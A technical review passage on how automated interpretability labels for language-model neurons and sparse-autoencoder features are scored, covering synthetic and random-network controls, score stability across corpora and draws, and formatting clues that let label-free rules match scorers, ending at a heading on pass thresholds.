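To score a label, an evaluator model reads it along with three words and picks the one that belongs to the hidden concept. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Some explainers received ten example words, two of them related to the concept. Others worked as agents that chose their own words, looked at the outputs and revised their guesses. A third group received examples and also worked as agents.

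| Explainer | Examples only | Own experiments only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

The agents did badly without examples because they tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a concept like arachnids. Over the whole benchmark, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

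The three-way choice is also lenient. For the road transport function, "car" and "bus" scored 0.98 but "train" only 0.13. GPT-4 described the concept as ground transportation vehicles, slightly too broad because it includes trains. An evaluator choosing between "bus", "skiing" and "Athena" would not notice this error. On string functions, GPT-4's descriptions passed the three-way test 82% of the time, but its code reproduced the functions exactly only 23% of the time.

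MAIA's developers used the same approach for images, testing MAIA on synthetic neurons that responded to visual concepts they had chosen. MAIA, one of the five methods in the crowd study of image models, is an agent built on a vision-language model. According to *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), it collects strongly activating images, crops them and tests its hypotheses over several rounds.

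### Can a score find the right label?

Researchers can also use known answers to test whether higher-scoring labels are more often correct. In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) built 54 text modules, each from a short phrase such as "related to math". Each module converts a text and its phrase into vectors and outputs a higher number the closer the two vectors are.

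Their labelling method has two steps:

1. Run the module on three-word phrases from a body of text, take 30 at random from the 50 that score highest, and have GPT-3 write five candidate labels.
2. For each candidate, have GPT-3 write ten sentences that fit the label and ten that don't. Keep the candidate with the largest difference in the module's average output.

The score in step 2 is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{Text}^+)-f(\text{Text}^-)\big]}{\sigma_f}$$

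where $f$ is the module's output and $\sigma_f$ is its standard deviation on ordinary text. Singh and colleagues then judged by hand whether the chosen label meant the same as the original phrase.

| Setting | Correct labels with step 2 | Correct labels without step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases from relevant text | 88% | 75% |
| Phrases from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Strong noise added to the outputs in step 1 | 68% | 46% |

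Choosing labels by score helped in every setting, and higher-scoring labels were more often correct. Many of the wrong labels were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory". Others missed the pattern, such as "language" for "ungrammatical".

These success rates are probably too optimistic for real features. Every synthetic unit has a short correct label, and a language model or text-embedding model already represents the concept well enough to run the unit. A real feature may respond to something that has no name, or to several unrelated things. Real features are also inactive on almost all text, whereas Singh and colleagues' modules return a graded value for every input. The explainer can therefore learn from even a loosely related phrase when it labels these modules. An explainer that fails on synthetic units is unlikely to do well on real features, but one that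 succeeds may still do poorly on real features.

The score can also rank a label that is too narrow above the correct one. In the earlier six-token example, the feature had an activation of 8 on "stop" after "don't" and 4 after "won't". Sentences written for the label "*stop* after *don't*" would average 8, while sentences written for the correct label, with half of each kind, would average 6.

*CoSy* (2024) scores labels for image models in a similar way. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the label, and the test compares the neuron's activations on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs. *LINE* still used the method in 2026. One of *CoSy*'s scores is the inverse AUC, so a label can again get a perfect score while covering only part of what activates the neuron. The result also depends on whether the text-to-image model depicts the concept correctly and whether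 the neuron responds to generated pictures as it does to photographs.

### Labels for features of random networks

A negative control works the other way round, by applying the labelling pipeline to something that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained SAEs on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

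- the normal trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the original embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels by fuzzing and detection. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the noise version scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

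A random network can produce features like these because it still converts each word into its own pattern of numbers, and an SAE can pick out that pattern. If the input is noise, the word's identity is lost before the network processes it. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is close to 0 when one token accounts for nearly all of the activation. Most features of random networks had low entropy, while entropy in the trained model rose in later layers.

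The paper's appendix lists individual features of the largest model. The "random" rows here come from the version that kept its embeddings.

| Network and layer | Active on | Label, shortened | Entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 16 | "record" | The token "record" | 0.001 | 0.97 |
| Random, 12 | "unted", as in "haunted" | The token "ol", often as a suffix | 0.025 | 0.93 |
| Trained, 0 | "Kre", as in "Kreber" | Words starting with "Re", often indicating repetition | 0.009 | 0.96 |
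| Trained, 20 | Starts of names such as "Dunham" | Partial segments of personal names | 0.639 | 0.90 |
| Noise, 4 | No clear pattern | Various nouns, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns | 0.566 | 0.46 |

The overlap could mean that the metric is broken, or that it correctly identifies labels that fit their features, but the features aren't interesting. The "record" feature supports the second reading. Its label is true, so it should score highly whether or not the network has learned anything. The low scores for the noise version also show that the pipeline doesn't give every label a high score.

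But the metric does make mistakes, since the labels in the second and third rows are wrong and both scored above 0.9. The scorer may have accepted "unted" because being a word ending was enough to distinguish it from randomly marked tokens. These two cases don't show how common such errors are, but the errors occur in both the trained network and the random one.

The second reading probably explains most of the overlap. Heap and colleagues also lean towards it, and say their results don't mean that SAEs on trained models learn nothing useful. In the random networks, labels scored worse the more tokens a feature responded to. Some features of the trained network, like the one for names, had both high entropy and a high score. Readers can't see this difference if a study reports only the average label score, so Heap and colleagues recommend reporting results for a randomised network as well.

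### Random directions in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with one part restricted:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values.
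- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature stay random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE, then used the labels to sort 50 activating and 50 random passages per feature. For one common SAE design, the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88 accuracy and the fully trained version averaged 0.90. On a test of editing facts in the model, the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the fully trained version scored 0.72.

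This result says less about labels than it seems to. The label score depends on when a feature is active, and the encoder, which controls that, was free to learn. The directions weren't very random either. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $d_0$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $d_0$, so the SAE can choose $u$ to suit the data. In the 2,304 dimensions used here, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, which makes 0.6 a large amount of freedom. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a meaningful direction would almost never lie within the allowed distance of any random start. That rules out a close match, but not a strong lean towards such a direction.

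The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues scored labels for a completely untrained SAE on a trained model. Its median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE and 0.51 for randomly assigned labels.

A rough comparison of these studies, which used different models and tests, suggests that high label scores require real text and an SAE that has learned from it, but not a trained language model. The scores are therefore weak evidence about what the language model has learned.

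Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the simpler of two settings, one SAE design explained about 67% of the variance in the data but closely matched only 3 of the true features. Another design matched nearly all of them in that setting, but only 43% when some features were much rarer than others. A label can therefore be correct for an SAE feature that doesn't correspond to anything in the underlying data.

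### False positives and false negatives in high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues' test of 300 high-scoring labels shows that a label can score high on a real neuron and still be wrong. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one in a sentence. To find false negatives, they had GPT-3.5 decide whether text that activated the neuron fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid and removed the rest.

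The precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 reported earlier give an average F1 of 0.56. Labels given to randomly chosen neurons had an F1 of 0, so the real labels contained information. Labels about form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other labels.

The errors often had a pattern. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes" was just as active on words for big changes. At least six of 100 labels with false negatives involved opposites like this. Another neuron, labelled "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday", "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", but inactive on days in other positions. Most false negatives, however, were unrelated to the label.

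F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation scores. All 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and within that narrow range a higher score was no sign of a better label. Simulation scores could still be useful over a wider range. The recall figure may slightly understate the labels' quality, because any activation above zero counted, and labels usually fit weak activations less well.

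Huang and colleagues attribute the high scores to the small number of random excerpts in OpenAI's test. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, there is about a 0.5% chance that five random excerpts will include it and reveal the error. Half of the sentences written to fit the label would reveal it.

They also tested whether several neurons with similar labels did better together, by training a simple classifier on the neurons' activations to predict whether a label fitted. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 similarly labelled neurons, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so most of the improvement came from having more neurons rather than from the labels.

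### Swapping activations

A neuron can be active on years even if the network doesn't use it to work with years. Huang and colleagues tested whether the network uses the neuron this way by copying activations from one input to another. For example, a tester runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activation, then runs the model on "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron's activation replaced by the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. They measured the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changed as predicted.

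They applied this to groups of neurons with labels about a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs, places and times. Together, these concepts covered about 80,000 labels. Each concept had two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. For each task, they selected neurons at random, by their label's score for the concept, or by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test prompts.

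Selecting neurons by label was about as good as selecting them at random. Labels about numbers did better than random but much worse than selecting by activations. The neurons did matter to the tasks, since swapping a whole layer or several layers together changed the answers, though no single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best followed the concept accounted for 80% of the effect, but selecting by label didn't find those neurons.

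This test included many labels with low scores, so its results may not apply to the 300 best ones. But for most of the concepts tested, someone using these labels to edit a model would have done about as well by choosing neurons at random.

### Scoring a label by the feature's effects

A label can instead describe what a feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B write words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. To score labels for such features, they developed intervention scoring:

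1. Collect 40 prompts that activate the feature, and cut each one off at the first token where it is active.
2. On ten of them, strengthen the feature and record which next tokens become more probable. An explainer writes a label from these lists.
3. On the other 30, have the model write up to eight tokens normally, and again with the feature strengthened.
4. Show each passage to a scorer and measure how probable it considers the label as a description of what the passage contains more of than usual.

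The score is

$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z\mid i)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z\mid g)\big]\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is the label, $G_I(x)$ is the text the model writes with the feature strengthened and $G(x)$ is the text it writes normally. If strengthening the feature raises the probability of the label "reputation" from 1% to 3% on every prompt, the score is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. A score of 0 means that the scorer finds the label no more likely after the change. Ablation scoring also intervenes on the model, but it tests predictions of the feature's activations, not a description of its effects.

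The strength of the intervention has to be the same for every feature. A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word whatever the prompt, which is easy to describe but reveals little about the feature's normal role. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted each intervention until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount, measured by the KL divergence. At the same strength, features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from a random SAE or features with shuffled labels. Scores were also higher in later layers, which are closer to the output.

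Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. On average, the features that were hardest to describe by their inputs were a little easier to describe by their effects, so a low fuzzing score isn't enough reason to call a feature uninterpretable. The two scores apply to different labels for the same feature, so the correlation doesn't mean that a good input label makes a bad output label. The correlation varied by layer and largely disappeared in early layers, where all intervention scores were low.

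*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) introduces two ways to write labels from a feature's effects, and tests every label on both the inputs that activate the feature and the outputs it promotes. Labels based on effects were often more abstract versions of the input labels. Combining them with labels written from the strongest activating examples gave the best results on both tests. A combined label for the "stop" feature might add that the feature makes an "-ing" verb more likely. Someone using the feature to find text needs the label to be right about its inputs, while someone using it to steer the model needs the label to be right about its effects.

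## What moves an automated score besides the label

An automated score depends on the label, but also on which passages the test uses, how the software prepares them, and which models write and apply the label. Two studies from 2026 measured how much these other factors matter. Van der Ben and colleagues reran the scoring pipeline, changing one choice at a time, and recorded how far each feature's score moved. Chen tried to get high scores on existing test items without reading any labels.

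### Rerunning the pipeline with one change

Van der Ben and colleagues used two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, with an SAE for each. In each experiment they scored between about 150 and 270 features and changed one of four things:

- **Corpus:** the passages came from the Pile (the mixed text collection on which both SAEs were trained), ordinary web pages, Wikipedia or computer code.
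- **Draw:** five times over, they picked ten passages at random from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly, then wrote and scored a new label.
- **Explainer:** either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the label.
- **Wording:** Gemini Flash paraphrased each label three times.

Gemini Flash then scored every label by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity (the FADE measure of how many strongly activating passages contain the concept). The table shows the ICC, the share of score variance that reflects lasting differences between features. Each cell lists Pythia-160M first, then Apertus-8B. Van der Ben and colleagues regard an ICC of 0.75 or more as good and below 0.5 as poor.

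| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label hardly changes its simulation or detection score if the test passages stay the same. Using the same model to paraphrase and score may have made the scores more consistent, but simulation still had an ICC of 0.80 on Pythia-160M when a different model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the paraphrases. With a new sample of passages, a feature's old simulation score does not predict its new one.

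Simulation scores can vary widely even when the label stays the same. For one Pythia-160M feature, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Three of the labels are identical as printed, yet they scored 0.73, 0.25 and −0.01 on simulation. The detection score was 0.65 every time. So checking that repeated runs produce similar labels doesn't establish that the scores are stable.

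Unrelated labels for the same feature can also get similar scores. One Apertus-8B feature got four unrelated labels from the four corpora: headings and introductions, physical properties of objects, attributed statements, and assembly code. Their simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. Each label was scored on passages from the corpus it came from, so all four may be partly right, but someone who had only one of them would badly misjudge what else activates the feature.

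An older experiment suggests how a corpus can produce a convincing label on its own. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in the sentences that most activated different directions in a model. The annotators found a pattern for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of randomly assembled sets of sentences. They found patterns even for random directions partly because a corpus has separate regions of similar text, so the top sentences for almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Testing a label on a second corpus would help reveal whether the pattern comes from the first corpus.

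Two of the weak results in the table may not apply to other versions of the same tests. The simulation test used one prediction per text. If it used 20 texts, as the detection test did, a correlation of 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.2, enough for scores to vary noticeably by chance. A token-by-token test has many more points to correlate.

Fuzzing had poor ICCs in every row, and Van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. But its average scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues had a median of about 0.76. If nearly every feature scores close to chance, there are few consistent differences between features, which keeps the ICC low. These results therefore don't show that fuzzing is unreliable in general.

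### Stable averages, unstable rankings

On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.71 on the Pile, 0.67 on web pages, 0.66 on Wikipedia and 0.57 on code. A feature's score on one corpus barely predicts its score on another (ICC = 0.03), even though the first three averages are close.

The average score can stay the same while the scores of individual features change, when those changes cancel out. If one feature's score goes from 0.9 to 0.3 and another's goes from 0.3 to 0.9, their average stays at 0.6 but their order reverses.

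To compare rankings, Van der Ben and colleagues took the $k$ best-scoring features under two conditions, $A$ and $B$, and divided the overlap between the lists by roughly what two random lists from $N$ features would have:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{|A\cap B|\,/\,|A\cup B|}{k/(2N-k)}$$

A lift of 1 is the overlap expected by chance. For detection on Pythia-160M, top-ten lists from different wordings had a lift of 42.9, equivalent to sharing nine of the ten features. Lists from the two explainers had a lift of 2.6, equivalent to sharing one. That seems low for an ICC of 0.75, but detection scores on 20 passages come in steps of 0.05, so many features probably tied for a place in the top ten.

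For simulation, the lift across draws was 0.8 on Pythia-160M and 1.0 on Apertus-8B, so two lists shared less than one feature on average. Someone choosing ten features for a detector would have got an almost entirely different set from another draw.

The averages weren't always stable either. Across the five draws they were:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus | Detection, Pythia |
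|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

The average simulation and purity scores change from draw to draw in almost the same way in both models, although the SAEs and features were different. Something about each draw seems to have moved all the scores together, perhaps a random seed that both experiments shared. On the fifth draw, the simulator's predictions were in the wrong direction on average, which is very unlikely to be chance with more than 150 features.

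A shift that affects every feature equally lowers this version of the ICC without changing how the features rank. But by a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, removing the shift would raise simulation's ICC across draws only to about 0.12 on Pythia-160M and 0.04 on Apertus-8B.

### Pipeline choices against SAE architecture

Researchers often use label scores to decide which SAE design is best, so Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three designs. They then estimated how much of the score variance came from each source. The table gives percentages, again with Pythia-160M first:

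| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

Each row adds up to about 100%, so the shares cover only these five sources and leave out lasting differences between features. Architecture accounts for very little except in detection on Apertus-8B. The direction of its effect also depends on the score. On Pythia-160M, the standard SAE scored higher than a newer design called Matryoshka on simulation (0.76 against 0.60), but Matryoshka was slightly ahead on detection.

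Some of the variation in scores that comes from the corpus is legitimate, since a feature for assembly code ought to behave differently on Wikipedia. But Van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and ordinary web pages, where specialisation is a less convincing explanation.

The effects in the table are most worrying for comparisons between papers. A single study can remove much of the problem by using the same corpus, explainer and scorer for two SAEs and averaging over several draws. A reader who compares a score of 0.70 in one paper with 0.65 in another doesn't have these controls.

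Tests that don't involve labels can distinguish between SAE designs much more clearly than tests that do. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) divides the spread between designs by the random movement in each design's score during training. A ratio of 1 means the differences between designs are no larger than the noise. The ratio was 14.2 for how accurately an SAE reconstructs the model's internal state, and 4.2 for how well its single best feature detects a known concept.

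Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed, so their shares of the variation don't include the effect of changing it, which was large for Transluce's two simulators. Changing the scorer can matter less when the score is pass or fail. In *From Input to Output*, two models gave the same result on 87% of the decisions about features' effects on the output.

### A stability check and a reporting checklist

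Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check to run before interpreting any difference in scores:

1. Choose one factor that shouldn't matter and repeat the evaluation with only that factor changed. Random draws are the default because they are cheap to repeat and often cause the most instability.
2. Compute the ICC over all features. Below 0.5, treat the scores as unreliable.
3. Compute the lift for the top-ranked features. Below 2, don't expect the same features to come out on top next time.

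For Pythia-160M, the five-draw experiment took about 6,000 model calls and six hours, so the check is practical for a study of a few hundred features. Passing it shows only that the scores are consistent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* similarly argues that an SAE benchmark can be repeatable, and even distinguish between SAE designs, without measuring what it is supposed to measure.

They also ask papers to report a minimum set of details:

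| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | ICC, lift for the top-ranked features, or both |

The scorer is missing from this list, probably because the study didn't vary it, but a paper should also report the scorer's name, version and prompt.

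### Getting the answers without the label

Researchers found a related problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) trained a model that saw only the second sentence, and on six of ten datasets it did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. The model could predict some of the answers from the second sentence's word choice and grammar.

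Chen applied the same idea to label tests. A label-free rule answers the items using only details of how the software built them, such as which tokens are marked or where a passage came from. If such a rule scores as high as a language model that has the label, the model's score alone isn't evidence that the label is good. Chen found three clues that such rules can use.

**The number of marked tokens** reveals the answer in many fuzzing tests. A typical run stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 has 20 activating and 5 non-activating passages. In the activating passages, the scoring software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In each non-activating passage, it marks as many tokens as have any activation at all in an activating passage on average, rounded up.

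The software doesn't mark the same number of tokens in activating and non-activating passages. For example, if each activating passage has activations of 8, 2 and 1, the software marks only the 8, but it counts three active tokens and so puts three marks in every non-activating passage. In the GPT-2 runs, activating passages had 1.9 marks on average and non-activating ones had 3.6. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, the proportion of highlighted tokens is the same in both groups, so the difference seems unintended.

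Chen's counting rule classifies a passage as active unless it has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to non-activating passages. Over 1,001 runs covering 500 features, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, versus 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

That comparison favors the rule, because the rule is given the number of marks in non-activating passages and a scorer is not. Chen therefore tried a second rule that looks at all the passages in a run and answers "active" for those with fewer marks than the maximum. It scored 0.905, and on 500 new features it scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs from Gemma 2 it scored 0.837 against 0.794, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. This rule still has an advantage, because it uses all 25 passages while the scorer gets five at a time.

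Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them by rerunning the scoring software. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 runs, which is good evidence that it is accurate.

**The position of the peak** can also raise a score. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long, and the software cuts them so that the strongest activation falls in the middle. In 91.3% of activating passages, the peak is on the ninth token. A simulator that always predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gets an average correlation of 0.732 without any information about what the feature responds to.

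A simple case shows why this works so well. Take 20 activating passages in which only the ninth token is active, always at the same strength, and 5 passages with no activation. Of the 425 tokens, 20 are active, and the rule picks out 25, including all of those 20. By the formula for yes-or-no vectors, the correlation is

$$\frac{425\times 20-20\times 25}{\sqrt{20\times 405\times 25\times 400}} \approx 0.89.$$

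Real features score lower because their activations vary in strength and spread to neighbouring tokens. The Gemma runs use longer passages in which the peak can fall anywhere, so the clue disappears and the middle-token rule has a correlation of 0.003.

The position of a mark can also reveal the answer in fuzzing. EleutherAI's current software, delphi, no longer centres its passages by default, but it always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in a non-activating passage. Only about 4% of activating passages have a mark there, so a rule that checks this one token scores 0.978. SAEBench also centres its passages, but it uses them for detection without marks, so these rules don't apply.

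**The order of the sequences** is the third clue in OpenAI's 2023 simulation data. For each neuron, the files list the five top-activating excerpts first, then random ones. Predicting 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for all other tokens gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulator, working from the labels, averaged 0.160. It didn't know the order of the files, so it can't have used this clue, but the comparison shows how high a score is possible just from telling the two kinds of excerpt apart.

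A predictor that gives every token its excerpt's true average activation scores 0.288, the highest score possible for any predictor that gives all the tokens in an excerpt the same value. A scorer could not follow this rule, because it requires the real activations.

### Within and between sequences

Knowing which excerpts activate a neuron isn't cheating. A label that correctly names the topic of the top excerpts deserves some credit for it. But a single correlation doesn't show whether the label also identifies the right tokens. Chen separates the two with an exact formula:

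$$r = \underbrace{r_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\,\sqrt{1-\hat\eta^2}}_{\text{within sequences}}+\underbrace{r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta}_{\text{between sequences}}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each sequence's average from both, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the real and predicted sequence averages, weighted by sequence length. The term $\eta^2$ is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between sequences, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions.

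Take two four-word passages, "Don't stop the music" and "Buses leave every hour", with one token per word. The feature has an activation of 8 on "stop" and 0 everywhere else. The overall mean is 1, and the squared deviations from it sum to 56. The passages have means of 2 and 0, which account for 8 of the 56, so $\eta^2 = 1/7$. Three sets of predictions give:

| Predicted as active | Score | Within | Between |
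|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.143 |
| Every word of the first passage, equally | 0.378 | 0 | 0.378 |
| "Don't" | −0.143 | −0.286 | 0.143 |

In the last row, $r_b$ is 1 because the prediction picks the right passage, and $r_w$ is −1/3 because it picks the wrong word. The score is therefore $-\tfrac13\times\tfrac67+\tfrac17 = -0.143$. The prediction in the middle row doesn't identify any word, and its score of 0.378 comes entirely from the between-sequence part.

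In Chen's results, Jev, the commercial model from the section on simulation, beat GPT-4's simulator by 0.037 on OpenAI's neurons. About 0.027 of that lead came from differences between sequences and 0.010 from differences within them. So Jev was mainly better at judging which excerpts were active, and only slightly better at finding the active tokens within an excerpt.

### Whether real scorers use the clues

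A clue in the data affects a score only if the scorer uses it. To test this, Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that each non-activating passage had the same marks as an activating passage of the same length. The counting rule's score then fell from 0.969 to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models that produced the stored scores, had scored 0.861 on the original items. Its score changed by −0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.005 to 0.003). A second model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher without the clues.

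Marking may also have affected another scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage if its middle token was unmarked. These passages might be harder to judge, but for Llama 3.1 70B the difference on the same passages was only 4 points and could be chance. Neither model seemed to reject passages because of the number of marks.

The shuffled-label control from the section on simulation tests more directly whether a scorer uses the label. On passages that Chen cut at random positions, shuffling the labels lowered Jev's average score from 0.331 to 0.013, and the right label scored higher than the shuffled one for 46 of 49 features. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from within sequences, so Jev was finding the active tokens and not just the active passages.

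The shuffled-label control tests how one particular scorer responds to a wrong label, whereas the label-free rule shows how high a score anyone could get without a label. Chen proposes treating a score as evidence about a label only if the right label scores higher than the best label-free rule on the same items and a shuffled label doesn't.

Training can teach a scorer to use clues other than the label. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's centred passages to predict which tokens were active. With labels it scored 0.526 on new features, and an identical model trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On randomly cut passages, the model trained with labels fell to 0.193. Anyone training a simulator, as Transluce did, should therefore check it on passages cut differently than those it was trained on.

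Chen also tested whether the position clue changes which features score highest. Jev's scores for 49 features on centred passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on randomly cut passages, and 0.51 with the scores of the middle-token rule. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, these correlations didn't show that the clue had distorted the ranking. The test may not be very sensitive, though. When Chen planted an artificial clue in the data, it raised Jev's scores but barely changed the ranking, so there was almost no distortion for the test to detect.

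Centred passages scored higher, averaging 0.478 against 0.331, because they were shorter. In a follow-up that varied length and centring separately, passages of 17 tokens scored 0.084 higher than passages of 64, while the clue from centring made almost no difference (−0.006).

The evidence on published SAE comparisons is also reassuring, but limited. Paulo and colleagues found that an SAE with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than one with 16,000. The counting rule scores lower on the larger SAE, so the clue would have shrunk that lead. In Chen's rerun with Llama, removing the clues changed the gap by only 0.004. But the rerun didn't reproduce the original lead, so it can't confirm that the larger SAE is better. Chen concludes that the level of a score on such items is weak evidence about the label, and that nothing so far shows published rankings to be wrong.

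### Why the two audits find different faults

Van der Ben and colleagues looked for scores that change when they shouldn't. A clue that is present in every run doesn't cause any change. If it adds 0.2 to every feature's score under every condition, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(s+0.2)=\operatorname{Var}(s)$$

and the ICC, the variance shares and the rankings all stay the same. The scores are 0.2 too high, but they are just as consistent as before.

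A clue can even make scores look more reliable. The middle-token rule works best for features whose activation is concentrated on a single token. If a scorer used that clue, it would consistently raise those features' scores more than the others'. The lasting differences between features would raise the ICC, even though they had nothing to do with the labels.

Chen's rules, by contrast, can show that a set of items is answerable without the label, but not whether a feature's score would be similar on another sample of passages. Even if the items contain no clues, a score based on only 20 of them can be unstable. Researchers who want to rely on their scores therefore need both kinds of check.

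### Chen's four remedies

1. **Report the best label-free rule beside every score**, using the same items. Researchers should choose the rules in advance, because a rule picked after seeing the results will look better than it is.
2. **Cut passages at random positions**, so that the peak can fall anywhere, and include the special token that marks the start of the text when computing activations. On Chen's randomly cut passages, the middle-token rule had a correlation of only 0.003.
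3. **Give non-activating passages the same pattern of marks as activating ones**, by drawing both from one distribution.
4. **Report the within-sequence part of a simulation score** separately from the total.

The third remedy comes with a guarantee. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of marks in activating and non-activating passages, and let $\text{TV}$ be the total variation distance between them, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Any rule that uses only the marks has

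$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac12\big(1+\text{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big).$$

If the two distributions match, no such rule can beat 0.5 on average. The second remedy doesn't guarantee this, because it removes the position clue but leaves differences between active and inactive sequences. The fourth remedy is therefore also needed, and that remedy works only if the simulator predicts a value for every token.

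## Choosing a pass threshold

Anyone who wants to use individual labels has to choose a pass threshold, the lowest score at which they accept a label. Published thresholds vary widely, and some serve more to divide up work than to show whether the labels are right.

### Thresholds in use

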